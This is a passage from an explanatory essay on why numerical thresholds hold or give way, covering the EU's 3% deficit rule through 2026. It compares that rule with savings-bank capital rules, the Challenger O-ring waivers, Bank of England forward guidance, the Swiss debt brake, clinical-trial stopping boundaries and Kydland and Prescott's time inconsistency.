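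By 2011 Italy had long since stopped growing at 5%, and the Commission did not insist on the required debt reduction. In a series of reports it found that Italy was not reducing its debt fast enough, but that weak growth, low inflation and other relevant factors excused it. But in November 2018, after a new Italian government planned a deficit of 2.4% for the following year, the Commission concluded that a procedure was justified. Italy cut the planned deficit to 2.04%, and the Commission dropped the matter. The threat had some effect on a large country, though far less than the formula required.

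### The pandemic and the 2024 framework

The six-pack contained a general escape clause, which lets all countries depart from their required budgets during a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU, provided this does not endanger their finances in the medium term. On 20 March 2020 the Commission proposed using it, and finance ministers agreed three days later. The average deficit in the EU reached almost 7% of GDP that year. The Council opened a procedure only against Romania, whose deficit had exceeded 3% before the pandemic.

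The clause set no end date. The Commission kept it in force for 2022 because economies had not fully recovered, and for 2023 because of the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. It lapsed at the end of 2023, and in July 2024 ministers opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. The suspension lasted longer than most people expected, but it was declared openly and applied to every member state.

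But governments did not go back to the old rules. By then the Pact had separate tests for the deficit, the debt, the growth of spending and the structural balance, which is the budget balance after removing one-off measures and the effects of booms and slumps. A government that failed one test could often point to another it had passed. Nobody can observe the structural balance directly, and economists often revise their estimates of it substantially. Gordo argues in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules* that these overlapping tests and provisional figures made it easier to justify non-compliance.

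Negotiators agreed on a new framework in February 2024, and it took effect that spring. Each government with a debt above 60% or a deficit above 3% now agrees on a limit to how fast its spending can grow, based on an analysis of where its debt is heading. It normally has four years to put its debt on a downward path, or seven if it promises reforms and investment. The main annual test is whether spending stays within that limit. The spending figure excludes interest payments and is adjusted for new taxes, so it depends much more on a government's own choices than the deficit does.

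The one-twentieth rule no longer applies. Countries with debt above 90% of GDP must now reduce it by one percentage point a year, and those with debt between 60% and 90% by half a point, according to the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*.

| Debt at the start of the year | Fall required by the 2011 rule | Fall required from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of GDP | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
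| 80% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 120% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 140% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The new requirement is easier for heavily indebted countries, which had mostly ignored the old one, and harder for those just over 60%.

The fines are also smaller. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts them at 0.05% of GDP every six months until a country complies. A country with a GDP of €1 trillion would pay €500 million each time, taking two years to reach the €2 billion it could have owed at once under the 2011 rules. The hope was that the Commission would be more willing to recommend a fine that a government could afford.

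*The European Union’s New Risk-Based Framework for Fiscal Rules* (2024), from the economics think tank INET, calls the reformed framework "overly complex, opaque and self-defeating". The charge of opacity is partly fair, because few people could check a spending limit derived from a long-term debt projection, whereas anyone could compare a deficit with 3%.

### Exceptions for defence and energy

The new framework included a national escape clause, which works like the general one but applies to a single country. A country can use it only in exceptional circumstances outside its government's control, and only if doing so doesn't endanger its finances in the medium term. Within a year, governments were using it to rearm. According to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026), a country may exceed its spending limit by up to 1.5% of GDP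 a year for defence from 2025 to 2028.

In 2026 the Commission extended the clause to energy spending. HNonline.sk's *Eurokomisia ponúkla Taliansku ústupky* (2026) reported on 3 June that the Commission was offering to let Italy use part of its defence allowance for energy investment. A day later the Commission loosened the rules for all members so that they could reduce their dependence on fossil fuels, because the war in Iran had caused an energy shock (Європейська правда, *Єврокомісія послаблює бюджетні правила ЄС через війну в Ірані*, 2026). Members can use the clause for energy spending of up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total over 2026 to 2028, within the existing ceiling of 1.5%.

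By late October eighteen countries had activated the escape clause (Heimberger, *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, 2026). Italy had applied in September to become the nineteenth, and ministers approved its request on 9 November. Its finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, welcomed the decision and described the clause as part of Italy's budget for 2027 (Di Capua, *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*, 2026). On the same day the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, told reporters that compliance was "imperative" for the credibility of the rules (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs*, 2026).

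A clause that two-thirds of the members have activated is no longer much of an exception. The circumstances are real, since no EU government chose the war in Ukraine or the one in Iran, but the extra defence spending is likely to last well beyond 2028. Heimberger expects that in 2029 governments will have to find the money elsewhere, probably by cutting social spending, or ask for more time.

### Where things stood in late 2026

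On 24 November 2026 the Commission published its verdicts on the draft budgets for 2027. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) lists ten countries with open deficit procedures. The Commission is holding eight of these procedures "in abeyance", the phrase used in 2003, but this time the countries remain bound by the Council's recommendations. It asked ministers to find that the other two, Bulgaria and Hungary, had taken no effective action. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'de 13 ülkenin bütçe disiplini mercek altında* notes that this could open the way to penalties. Bulgaria had passed every entry test in June 2025 and adopted the euro in January 2026, less than a year before the Commission's verdict.

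A "compliant" verdict no longer means that a country's deficit is below 3%. France and Italy both received one while still in a deficit procedure, because their plans kept to their spending limits. The Netherlands and Luxembourg had no open procedure, but the Commission judged them at risk of "material non-compliance". Germany and Finland got a milder warning. Bonini (2026) remarks in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* that the old champions of austerity were breaking the rules while the countries they used to lecture were following them.

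Germany's deficit was also heading above 3%. The Commission found that Germany did not meet the deficit criterion and that defence spending did not fully explain the excess, according to a passage quoted in il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026). It still decided not to propose a procedure, because the unexplained part was small and the forecasts for 2026 were uncertain. The Italian newspaper called this a disgrace. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) records that Lithuania received the same treatment in the same report, which makes the case for favouritism less clear.

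In its reasoning, the Commission first works out how much of an excess over the 3% limit comes from spending permitted under the defence clause, then judges only the remainder. A government that used its whole allowance could therefore run a deficit of up to about 4.5% and still have an explanation the Commission accepts.

Istat, Italy's statistics office, confirmed that the country's deficit for 2025 was 3.1% of GDP. Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen* reported in September 2026 that the tenth of a point above the original 3% limit had kept Italy in the procedure. A figure below 3% would have let it out a year before an election in which the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wanted to campaign on her careful management of public money. The Commission may close the case in spring 2027, partly because it will take the new clause into account when it judges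 later deficits.

### Has the limit restrained anyone?

The EU has never fined a country for the size of its deficit. Spain's fine in 2015 was for misreporting. The limit may still have kept governments from borrowing more, and several researchers have tried to find out whether it did.

The Compliance Tracker's database records only whether each country's figures met the numerical limits, without accounting for the exceptions. For the deficit, a country passes if it stays within 3%, or exceeds it by no more than half a percentage point for a single year. From 1998 to 2021, countries passed slightly more than half of the tests across the Pact's four main rules. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland passed two-thirds or more. Portugal, Greece, Italy and France passed a third or less.

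These scores depend heavily on the economy. The rules were easiest to meet in good years, when governments should have been saving. In 2007, after several such years, more than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt rules. Ireland and Spain both had budget surpluses and debts well below 60% of GDP, but much of their tax revenue came from a property boom. By 2010 Ireland's deficit was about 32% of GDP, mostly because the government had rescued the banks.

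A pass rate cannot show what governments would have done without the rules. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, tried to estimate this for the International Monetary Fund. They used budget figures for EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017 and compared years when a country was subject to the 3% limit with years when it was not. The years without the limit included those of EU members before they adopted it and those of seven countries that never adopted it, such as Switzerland and Turkey.

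The average deficits of the two groups were almost the same, at 2.7% of GDP with the limit and 3.0% without it. But the groups differed in income, debt, inflation, population and much else. Caselli and Wingender therefore estimated each country's probability of adopting the limit in a given year, based on such characteristics, and gave more weight to years without the limit in which adoption looked likely:

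weight = probability / (1 − probability)

A year with an 80% probability gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.25. After this adjustment, the limit appears to have reduced deficits by an average of 1.5% of GDP. The effect was greatest on the largest deficits. At the level that only one year in twenty exceeded, deficits were 3.1 points smaller than in the comparison group. At the other end of the range, surpluses were 1.2 points smaller, though this effect was not statistically significant.

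They call the limit a "magnet" because budgets became more concentrated around it. Of every 100 yearly budgets, about 20 moved into the middle of the range, 17 from larger deficits and 3 from larger surpluses. But this middle runs from a deficit of 4.3% to a surplus of 3.3%, so it includes balanced budgets and many deficits over the limit. The finding is better evidence that extreme budgets became rarer than that governments aimed for 3%.

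Most of the estimated 1.5 points comes from the weighting, since the raw difference was only 0.3. Other ways of calculating the weights gave similar results, but none can correct for unmeasured differences. Many countries also adopted the limit on the day they joined the EU, and Caselli and Wingender acknowledge that separating the effect of the limit from that of joining requires further assumptions. The study also uses reported deficits, so any accounting tricks that lower them count as improvement.

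The wider research has a similar weakness. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined the results of 30 studies of numerical budget rules. The rules appeared to reduce deficits and debt, but governments that dislike borrowing are more likely to adopt a rule, and they would have had smaller deficits anyway. Studies that ignored this selection found stronger effects. An earlier version of the paper (Heinemann et al., 2016) also found that journal articles were more likely than working papers to report that rules worked, which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished. Together, these two problems left the overall effect short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

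Selection bias is probably less of a problem for the 3% limit than for a rule that a government writes for itself, because countries joined the EU for many reasons and few can have joined to have their deficits capped. Caselli and Wingender's result is therefore somewhat more believable than that of the average study of this kind, but their exact figure deserves little trust.

Other evidence comes from the procedure itself. Franchino found that euro governments under inspection while they drafted their budgets cut their deficits by an average of 0.46% of GDP, even though the procedure had never led to penalties. In regressions on the tracker's data, countries in a procedure also did about half a point of GDP better against the structural-balance rule. Governments enter the procedure after unusually bad years, so some improvement would probably have come anyway. But opposition parties, newspapers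 and lenders notice when a government is in the procedure, and a finance minister can use it as an argument against colleagues who want to spend more. Mitterrand's officials wanted the 3% figure in 1981 for much the same purpose.

Governments can also move toward a limit, and the clearest evidence is the 0.5% margin the Commission allowed after 2011. To leave room for errors and surprises, it treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed its target for the structural balance or for spending by no more than 0.5% of GDP. But governments came to treat the margin as part of their budget, and between 2011 and 2019 the average shortfall among countries that missed their targets settled close to 0.5%. The 3% limit may work the same way, because it gives a government with a deficit of 5% a reason to cut and one with a deficit of 2% little reason to save for the next recession.

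## Have thresholds in other fields held any better?

Some thresholds in other fields have held better. Switzerland has mostly kept to a constitutional limit on federal spending since 2003, and medical researchers routinely follow statistical rules for ending trials early. Other thresholds gave way at least as easily as the euro's. American regulators twice lowered the capital requirement for savings banks while the banks' capital was falling towards it. NASA kept launching the Space Shuttle with damage that the design did not allow, and the Bank of England replaced an unemployment threshold after six months.

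### American savings banks in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations were American savings banks that lent mostly to home buyers. Their mortgages had interest rates fixed for decades, so when market rates soared around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers. The rules required them to hold capital of at least 5% of their insured deposits. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

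The savings and loan industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The industry's regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut the capital requirement to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982 to keep institutions officially solvent. Later that year Congress removed the number from the statute and required only "adequate reserves". By then the industry's capital, excluding intangible items, had fallen from 5.3% of its assets to 0.5%.

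The Board also loosened how it measured capital. Suppose a healthy savings bank took over an insolvent one that owed depositors $100,000 and owned a $100,000 mortgage paying 8%. With market rates far above 8%, the mortgage might be worth only $80,000. The buyer could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill, which counted towards its capital. From July 1982 it could write off that goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year, while recording the mortgage's return to full value as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Taking over the insolvent bank therefore produced a paper profit of $1,500 a year for the first decade. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's reported capital.

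At the end of 1984, 71 savings banks with assets of $14.8 billion were insolvent under the Board's accounting rules. When goodwill and other intangibles were excluded, 695 were insolvent, with assets of $360 billion. The Board could act only on the official figures, so its own lenient accounting rules prevented it from closing most of the 695.

The Board could not have afforded to close the insolvent savings banks anyway. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured them held $6.3 billion, and the Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem. Many officials also believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. They were partly right, because rates fell and many savings banks returned to profit in 1983. But the Board let the insolvent ones keep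 growing, and they moved into risky property lending that Congress and several states had recently allowed. When the Board tried to tighten its rules in 1984, the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought it.

The FDIC puts the final cost at about $160 billion. The lower threshold explains only part of this, because the new lending powers and a collapse in property prices would have caused large losses even under the old requirement.

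### The tripwire of 1991

Regulators of commercial banks were also reluctant to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, regulators failed to get the bank to raise its capital or fix the causes of the shortage. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO thought they should have been more forceful in 37 of the cases, and it called for a "tripwire system" that would require them to act.

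Congress passed such a law the same year. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes how it works. A bank is undercapitalised if its capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and significantly undercapitalised below 6%. Two other ratios can also put it in these categories. Each step down brings harsher restrictions, beginning with a compulsory plan to restore capital. Once a bank's tangible equity, the most solid form of capital, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days. They can do something else only if the bank's regulator and the FDIC agree and explain in writing why it would better protect the insurance fund.

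The system had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the thresholds. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed, and every one of them had cost the insurance fund money;
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks;
- 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund;
- 30 had recovered.

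Another 25 banks failed without ever registering as undercapitalised. Their median loss to the fund was 29.1% of their assets, compared with 27.7% for the failed banks that had gone through the process. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, the process appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The main weakness was that capital falls late, because months may pass between a borrower stopping payment and the bank recording the loss. Of the banks that failed after crossing a threshold, nearly half failed within two quarters of crossing it. For 40% of them, the first threshold to take effect was one of the two lower ones.

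Regulators usually knew about the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks whose records GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for about 21 months. But being on a watch list did not oblige anyone to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received their first enforcement action in their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for later failures, so regulators did improve.

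GAO found that the share of bad loans gave an earlier warning than capital did. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised a bank's estimated chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. An earlier trigger would also flag more healthy banks, and GAO acknowledged that unnecessary intervention can be expensive.

Still, nobody lowered these thresholds during the crisis, whereas the Board had lowered its own in the 1980s. Regulators told GAO that the law helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to give the banks more time. The banking agencies' inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately, but that its dependence on capital limited what it could achieve (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). The government treated the largest banks more gently, using emergency powers to support several of them, including Citigroup.

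### Damaged seals on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup behind the first. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the design allowed zero damage to them.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced how that limit moved.

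| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burns 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | The review for the next flight does not discuss it |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests show that the backup ring may not seal | NASA reclassifies the joint as lacking a dependable backup, then waives the rule that requires one |
| February to March 1984 | Gas damages rings in two joints on one flight | NASA accepts damage of up to 0.090 inches |
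| January to February 1985 | Gas gets past the first ring in two main joints on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April to July 1985 | A ring loses 0.171 inches and never seals; gas damages the backup too | NASA imposes a "launch constraint" and waives it for every later flight |

The 0.090-inch limit had some evidence behind it. Thiokol calculated that the gas could not burn away more than that, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. Then a ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum. NASA concluded that the leak test had been too weak to detect that this ring would not seal, and it raised the test pressure. But the stronger test blew more holes in the protective putty, and NASA and Thiokol knew that such holes exposed the rings to hot gas.

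A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed this one and could also waive it, which he did for six flights in a row. NASA's senior managers apparently never learned of the constraint. On 23 January 1986 staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Five days later Challenger took off with its joints at an estimated 31°F (about −1°C). A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

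The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers opposed launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision did not know about this or about the recent history of the O-ring seals. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference where NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold. The managers compared temperatures on the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. Across all the flights, O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

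The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA the "normalization of deviance", which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as the process by which departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, become ingrained in an organisation. Each review in effect compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted. No single step looked large, and nobody went back to ask why NASA was still flying with a joint that should have suffered no damage. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that the people involved "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, thought NASA had lowered its standards because it "got away with it last time".

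The commission mostly criticised managers for ignoring warnings. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan thinks the focus on rule-breaking managers distracted people from the belief engineers and managers had come to share that nothing was seriously wrong. Much of the record supports Vaughan, because the exceptions usually came with test data, a written rationale and an authorised signature. But not every engineer shared that belief. In January 1979, more than two years before the first flight, NASA engineers called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable", and in 1985 Thiokol's own engineers warned of a fatal accident.

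### The Bank of England and 7% unemployment

By August 2013, the Bank of England's interest rate had been 0.5% for more than four years. In the Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), its rate-setting committee said it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The committee wanted to assure businesses and households that borrowing would stay cheap while the economy recovered.

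It chose 7% because Bank staff estimated that unemployment could fall to about 6.5% in the medium term before it began to push up inflation. Since interest rates take time to work, the committee wanted to reconsider them somewhat before that point. It also set three "knockouts", any of which would end the commitment early:

- The committee judges that inflation is more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months' time.
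- People's expectations of inflation in the medium term are no longer in line with the 2% target.
- A separate committee at the Bank finds that low rates seriously threaten financial stability and that regulators cannot contain the threat.

The committee called 7% unemployment a "threshold" rather than a "trigger". Even without a knockout, it promised only to reconsider rates when unemployment reached that level, not to raise them.

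Most people expected this to take years. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* noted that the economy would need about 750,000 more jobs. But by November almost all forecasters in a Reuters survey expected the Bank to lower its unemployment forecast, according to minutes from the Bank of England (2013). In January 2014 the statistics office reported that unemployment had fallen to 7.1%. On 12 February the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance based on its estimate of spare capacity in the economy and a long list of indicators.

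Carney, the Bank's governor, had argued in a letter that the threshold would still work if the economy surprised the Bank. If productivity grew quickly, unemployment would fall slowly and rates could stay low for longer, and "the opposite is also true". Productivity stayed weak and unemployment fell quickly, which by his reasoning was a case for considering higher rates sooner. But wages were growing slowly and inflation had fallen back to about 2%, so the committee left the rate unchanged. Its next move, in August 2016, was a cut. The rate did not go above 0.5% until August 2018, when unemployment was about 4%.

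The Bank never broke its promise, because it had not said what it would do at 7%. It was probably also right to keep rates low, since inflation fell to around zero in 2015. But the threshold was also meant to help people predict when rates might rise, and it did that poorly. Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the OBR, had taken it seriously. *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) checked the OBR's December forecast against the threshold and the knockouts two months before the Bank dropped them.

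### Switzerland's debt brake

Swiss federal debt more than doubled in the 1990s, and in December 2001 about 85% of voters approved a "debt brake". Article 126 of the constitution now limits federal spending to expected revenue, adjusted for the state of the economy. The government calculates the limit as follows:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend GDP / actual GDP)

Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce in a normal year. Suppose the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs. If GDP is 2% below trend, the spending ceiling is 80 / 0.98, or 81.6 billion, so the government may run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If GDP is 2% above trend, the ceiling is 78.4 billion, and the government must run a 1.6 billion surplus. These deficits and surpluses should roughly cancel out over time, keeping the debt stable in francs.

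Parliament can raise the ceiling for exceptional needs, such as a disaster or a severe recession, if a majority of all the members of each chamber (101 of 200 and 24 of 46) vote for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The extra spending goes into a special account, and since 2010 the government has normally had six years to make up for it by staying below the ordinary ceiling. A second account records ordinary overspending. If the shortfall in that account exceeds 6% of a year's spending, the government must remove the excess within three years.

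Federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to about 97 billion in 2019, or from roughly a quarter of GDP to 13%. This was more than the rule required. Ministries regularly spent less than their budgets and revenue often exceeded forecasts. Under the rule, the resulting surpluses reduced the debt instead of paying for new programmes.

The debt brake has not always held, however. When it took effect in 2003, revenue was so weak that complying at once would have required very large cuts, so parliament gave the government until 2007. During the pandemic, parliament used the procedure for exceptions as intended to allow more than 20 billion francs of extra spending, but in 2022 it decided that six years was too short for repayment and extended the period to 2035. It also expected most of the repayment to come from ordinary surpluses and central-bank profits, so that few programmes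 would have to shrink.

The spending ceiling and the special majority are in the constitution, which parliament cannot change without a referendum. The repayment period is in an ordinary law, and parliament changed it. Similarly, the EU's 3% limit has survived while the laws around it have changed repeatedly. Politicians have also tried to bypass the ceiling itself. In June 2024 the upper chamber rejected a proposal for a 15-billion-franc fund for the army and Ukraine that would have been exempt from it.

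### When to stop a clinical trial

Researchers running a drug trial have good reason to look at the results before the end, so that they can stop giving patients a placebo if the drug clearly works, or stop giving them the drug if it does harm. But the more often they look, the more likely they are to mistake chance for a real effect. With the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. If researchers run the test five times as the data come in and stop at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14%.

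In *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979), O'Brien and Fleming proposed a much stricter standard for the early looks. It uses the z-score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences typically vary by chance. For look number k out of a planned total of K, the z-score must reach:

boundary = C × √(K / k)

The constant C keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%. With five equally spaced looks, it is 2.04.

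| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. At the first look, chance alone would produce a result that meets the standard in about one in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the standard is only slightly stricter than the z-score of 1.96 required in a trial with a single test.

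The US Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used boundaries of this kind. It gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 heart attack survivors and scheduled seven reviews of the results. At four reviews in a row, between October 1979 and April 1981, the z-score was above 1.96 but below the boundary, and the trial continued. In October 1981 the score reached 2.82, against a boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped nine months early. By then 9.8% of the placebo group had died, compared with 7.2% of the propranolol group.

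In most large clinical trials, the people who want a particular result, such as the doctors treating the patients and the company paying for the trial, do not know which group is doing better. A statistician prepares the figures for an independent committee of doctors and statisticians, which reviews them and recommends whether to stop the trial. The company or organisation running the trial formally decides, but it is hard for it to argue with a recommendation based on data it has not seen.

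Committees weigh the boundaries alongside side effects and results from other trials, and they may recommend continuing after a drug's results have crossed the boundary. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 that addressed the same questions and ran to the end, and found markedly larger effects in the trials that stopped early.

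A stopping rule also does not limit what a company does after it ends a trial. In March 2019 Biogen ended two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after an interim analysis met a preset rule for futility, meaning the trials were unlikely to succeed. Seven months later it announced that fuller data from one of the trials showed a benefit. American regulators approved the drug in 2021, although their outside advisers had opposed it.

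### Who measured, who decided and what followed

The table treats the two American banking rules separately because their consequences differed so much. The entries on how automatically consequences followed are judgements.

| Threshold | Who measured | Who decided | How automatic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks, 5% capital | The banks, under their regulator's accounting rules | The same regulator | Low: it could change the number and choose whether to act | Lowered twice in fourteen months |
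| Banks since 1991, 8% to 2% capital | The banks, with checks by examiners | Regulators, within limits set by law | High: closure normally within 90 days | Held, but took effect too late |
| Shuttle seals, no damage | NASA and its contractor | NASA's managers | Low: the manager responsible could waive it | Raised repeatedly |
| Bank of England, 7% unemployment | The statistics office | The Bank's committee | None: crossing it led to a discussion | Replaced after six months |
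| Swiss spending ceiling | The finance ministry and government economists | Parliament, within limits set by the constitution | High: excess spending lowers later ceilings | Held, with longer to repay |
| Trial boundaries | An independent committee and its statistician | The trial's sponsor, on the committee's advice | Medium: a strong convention | Usually held |

Independent measurement alone was not enough to make a threshold hold. The Bank of England had no control over the unemployment figures, but its threshold lasted the shortest time. The Swiss government calculates its own ceiling, and that threshold has mostly held.

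The consequences seem to have mattered more. The two thresholds with the most automatic consequences survived a financial crisis and a pandemic, while all three with weak consequences gave way. Clinical trials are a partial exception, because the sponsor can ignore the committee. Separating the people who see the results from those who want to go ahead probably helps protect the threshold there. At NASA, by contrast, one manager was responsible for having the boosters ready, imposing the launch constraint and waiving it.

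Exceptions also differed in what they required. A Swiss government that breaks the ceiling has to offset the excess spending later, though it now has until 2035. A waiver for a Shuttle launch required only paperwork, and the sixth was no harder to get than the first.

These cases are not a random sample. Challenger is famous because a threshold gave way and people died, and few writers would cover a launch that NASA cancelled over a damaged seal. The thresholds that held also had other advantages. Sponsors follow the rules on interim looks partly because drug regulators may distrust the trial if they don't. Switzerland began with modest debts, and its economy grew while interest rates fell below zero.

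Germany provides a check on the Swiss result, because it put a similar rule in its constitution in 2009. The rule limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP and required a plan to repay exceptional borrowing. In March 2025, when Germany was eager to rearm and repair its infrastructure, parliament amended the constitution by the required two-thirds majority. The amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP and a separate €500 billion investment fund from the limit.

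## Why do decision-makers give way, and when are they right to?

Germany could have had good reason both to adopt its debt limit in 2009 and to loosen it in 2025, though it may have been wrong about one of them. Economists have known since the 1970s that a government can have good reason to make a promise and later to break it, even if it has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed. They call this problem time inconsistency.

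### A promise worth making and worth breaking

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses houses on a flood plain to explain the problem. Suppose a government has always built levees to protect such houses and now promises to stop. To use invented figures, living on the plain is worth €20 million to the people who would build there. Without a levee, floods would do €100 million of damage. A levee would prevent all of it and cost taxpayers €60 million.

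| What happens | Benefit to residents | Flood damage | Cost of levee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds on the plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People build, and the government breaks its promise | 20 | 0 | −60 | −40 |
| People build, and the government keeps its promise | 20 | −100 | 0 | −80 |

Before anyone builds on the plain, the promise is the best policy, because people who believe it will stay away. Once the houses are there, keeping the promise costs €80 million, while breaking it by building the levee costs €40 million, so the government should build the levee. People can foresee this, so they build their houses, taxpayers pay for the levee, and the country ends up €40 million worse off than if the government had been unable to build levees.

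Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available, given what has already happened and how later decisions will be made. They stress that such a policy can produce poor results even when the government considers the whole future, because by the time it decides, it can no longer influence the choices people made based on what they expected it to do. For example, once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

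The article's main example is inflation, which it links to unemployment as follows:

unemployment = normal rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

λ measures how strongly unemployment reacts to unexpected inflation. If λ is 0.5, the normal unemployment rate is 5% and people expect no inflation, a central bank can lower unemployment to 4% by creating 2% inflation. But people will come to expect the 2%. Unemployment then returns to 5% and the inflation remains, so a bank that had to keep prices stable would have done better.

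The background paper for the two economists' Nobel Prize (2004) presents time inconsistency as the article's key insight. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* adds examples from taxation and bank supervision. For instance, a regulator may promise to close insolvent banks, but the banks' owners know that closing them costs money.

Joining the euro changed governments' incentives in a similar way. Before 1999 a low deficit could earn a country membership. Afterwards it already had the reward, and only the threat of penalties remained, as de Haan, Berger and Jansen (2003) note in *The End of the Stability and Growth Pact?*

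Time inconsistency does not explain every case. Kydland and Prescott contrast policy towards people, who form expectations, with a "game against nature". The Space Shuttle's rubber seals behaved the same way whatever anyone expected NASA to do, so time inconsistency cannot explain why NASA accepted more and more damage to them.

### Judges who may be next

The finance ministers who judged France and Germany in 2003 also drafted budgets of their own. De Haan and colleagues consider this the most severe weakness of the Stability and Growth Pact. They compared the Pact with strong balanced-budget rules in American states, which have six features:

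- They apply to actual results, rather than plans.
- Politicians cannot suspend them.
- Anyone affected can complain of a breach.
- An independent body enforces them.
- The penalties are large.
- They are difficult to amend.

They judged that the excessive deficit procedure applied to results, had large penalties and was hard to amend, but lacked the other three features.

Ministers also have a reason to be lenient because they meet for years. Suppose a minister gains 1 point from punishing a neighbour, because discipline makes the shared currency slightly safer. A penalised country loses 10 points and will vote to penalise those who punished it. A minister with a 20% chance of breaking the limit next year therefore expects to lose 2 points by being strict, so leniency is the better choice. A minister with a 5% chance expects to lose only half a point, less than the gain from being strict.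 The lenient ministers do not need a secret deal, as long as each remembers how the others voted.

Repeated meetings can also make ministers stricter, if they believe that excusing one country would end the discipline they all benefit from. But in 2003 that benefit was hard to see. De Haan and colleagues point out that interest rates on German bonds did not rise substantially when the Council declared Germany's deficit excessive.

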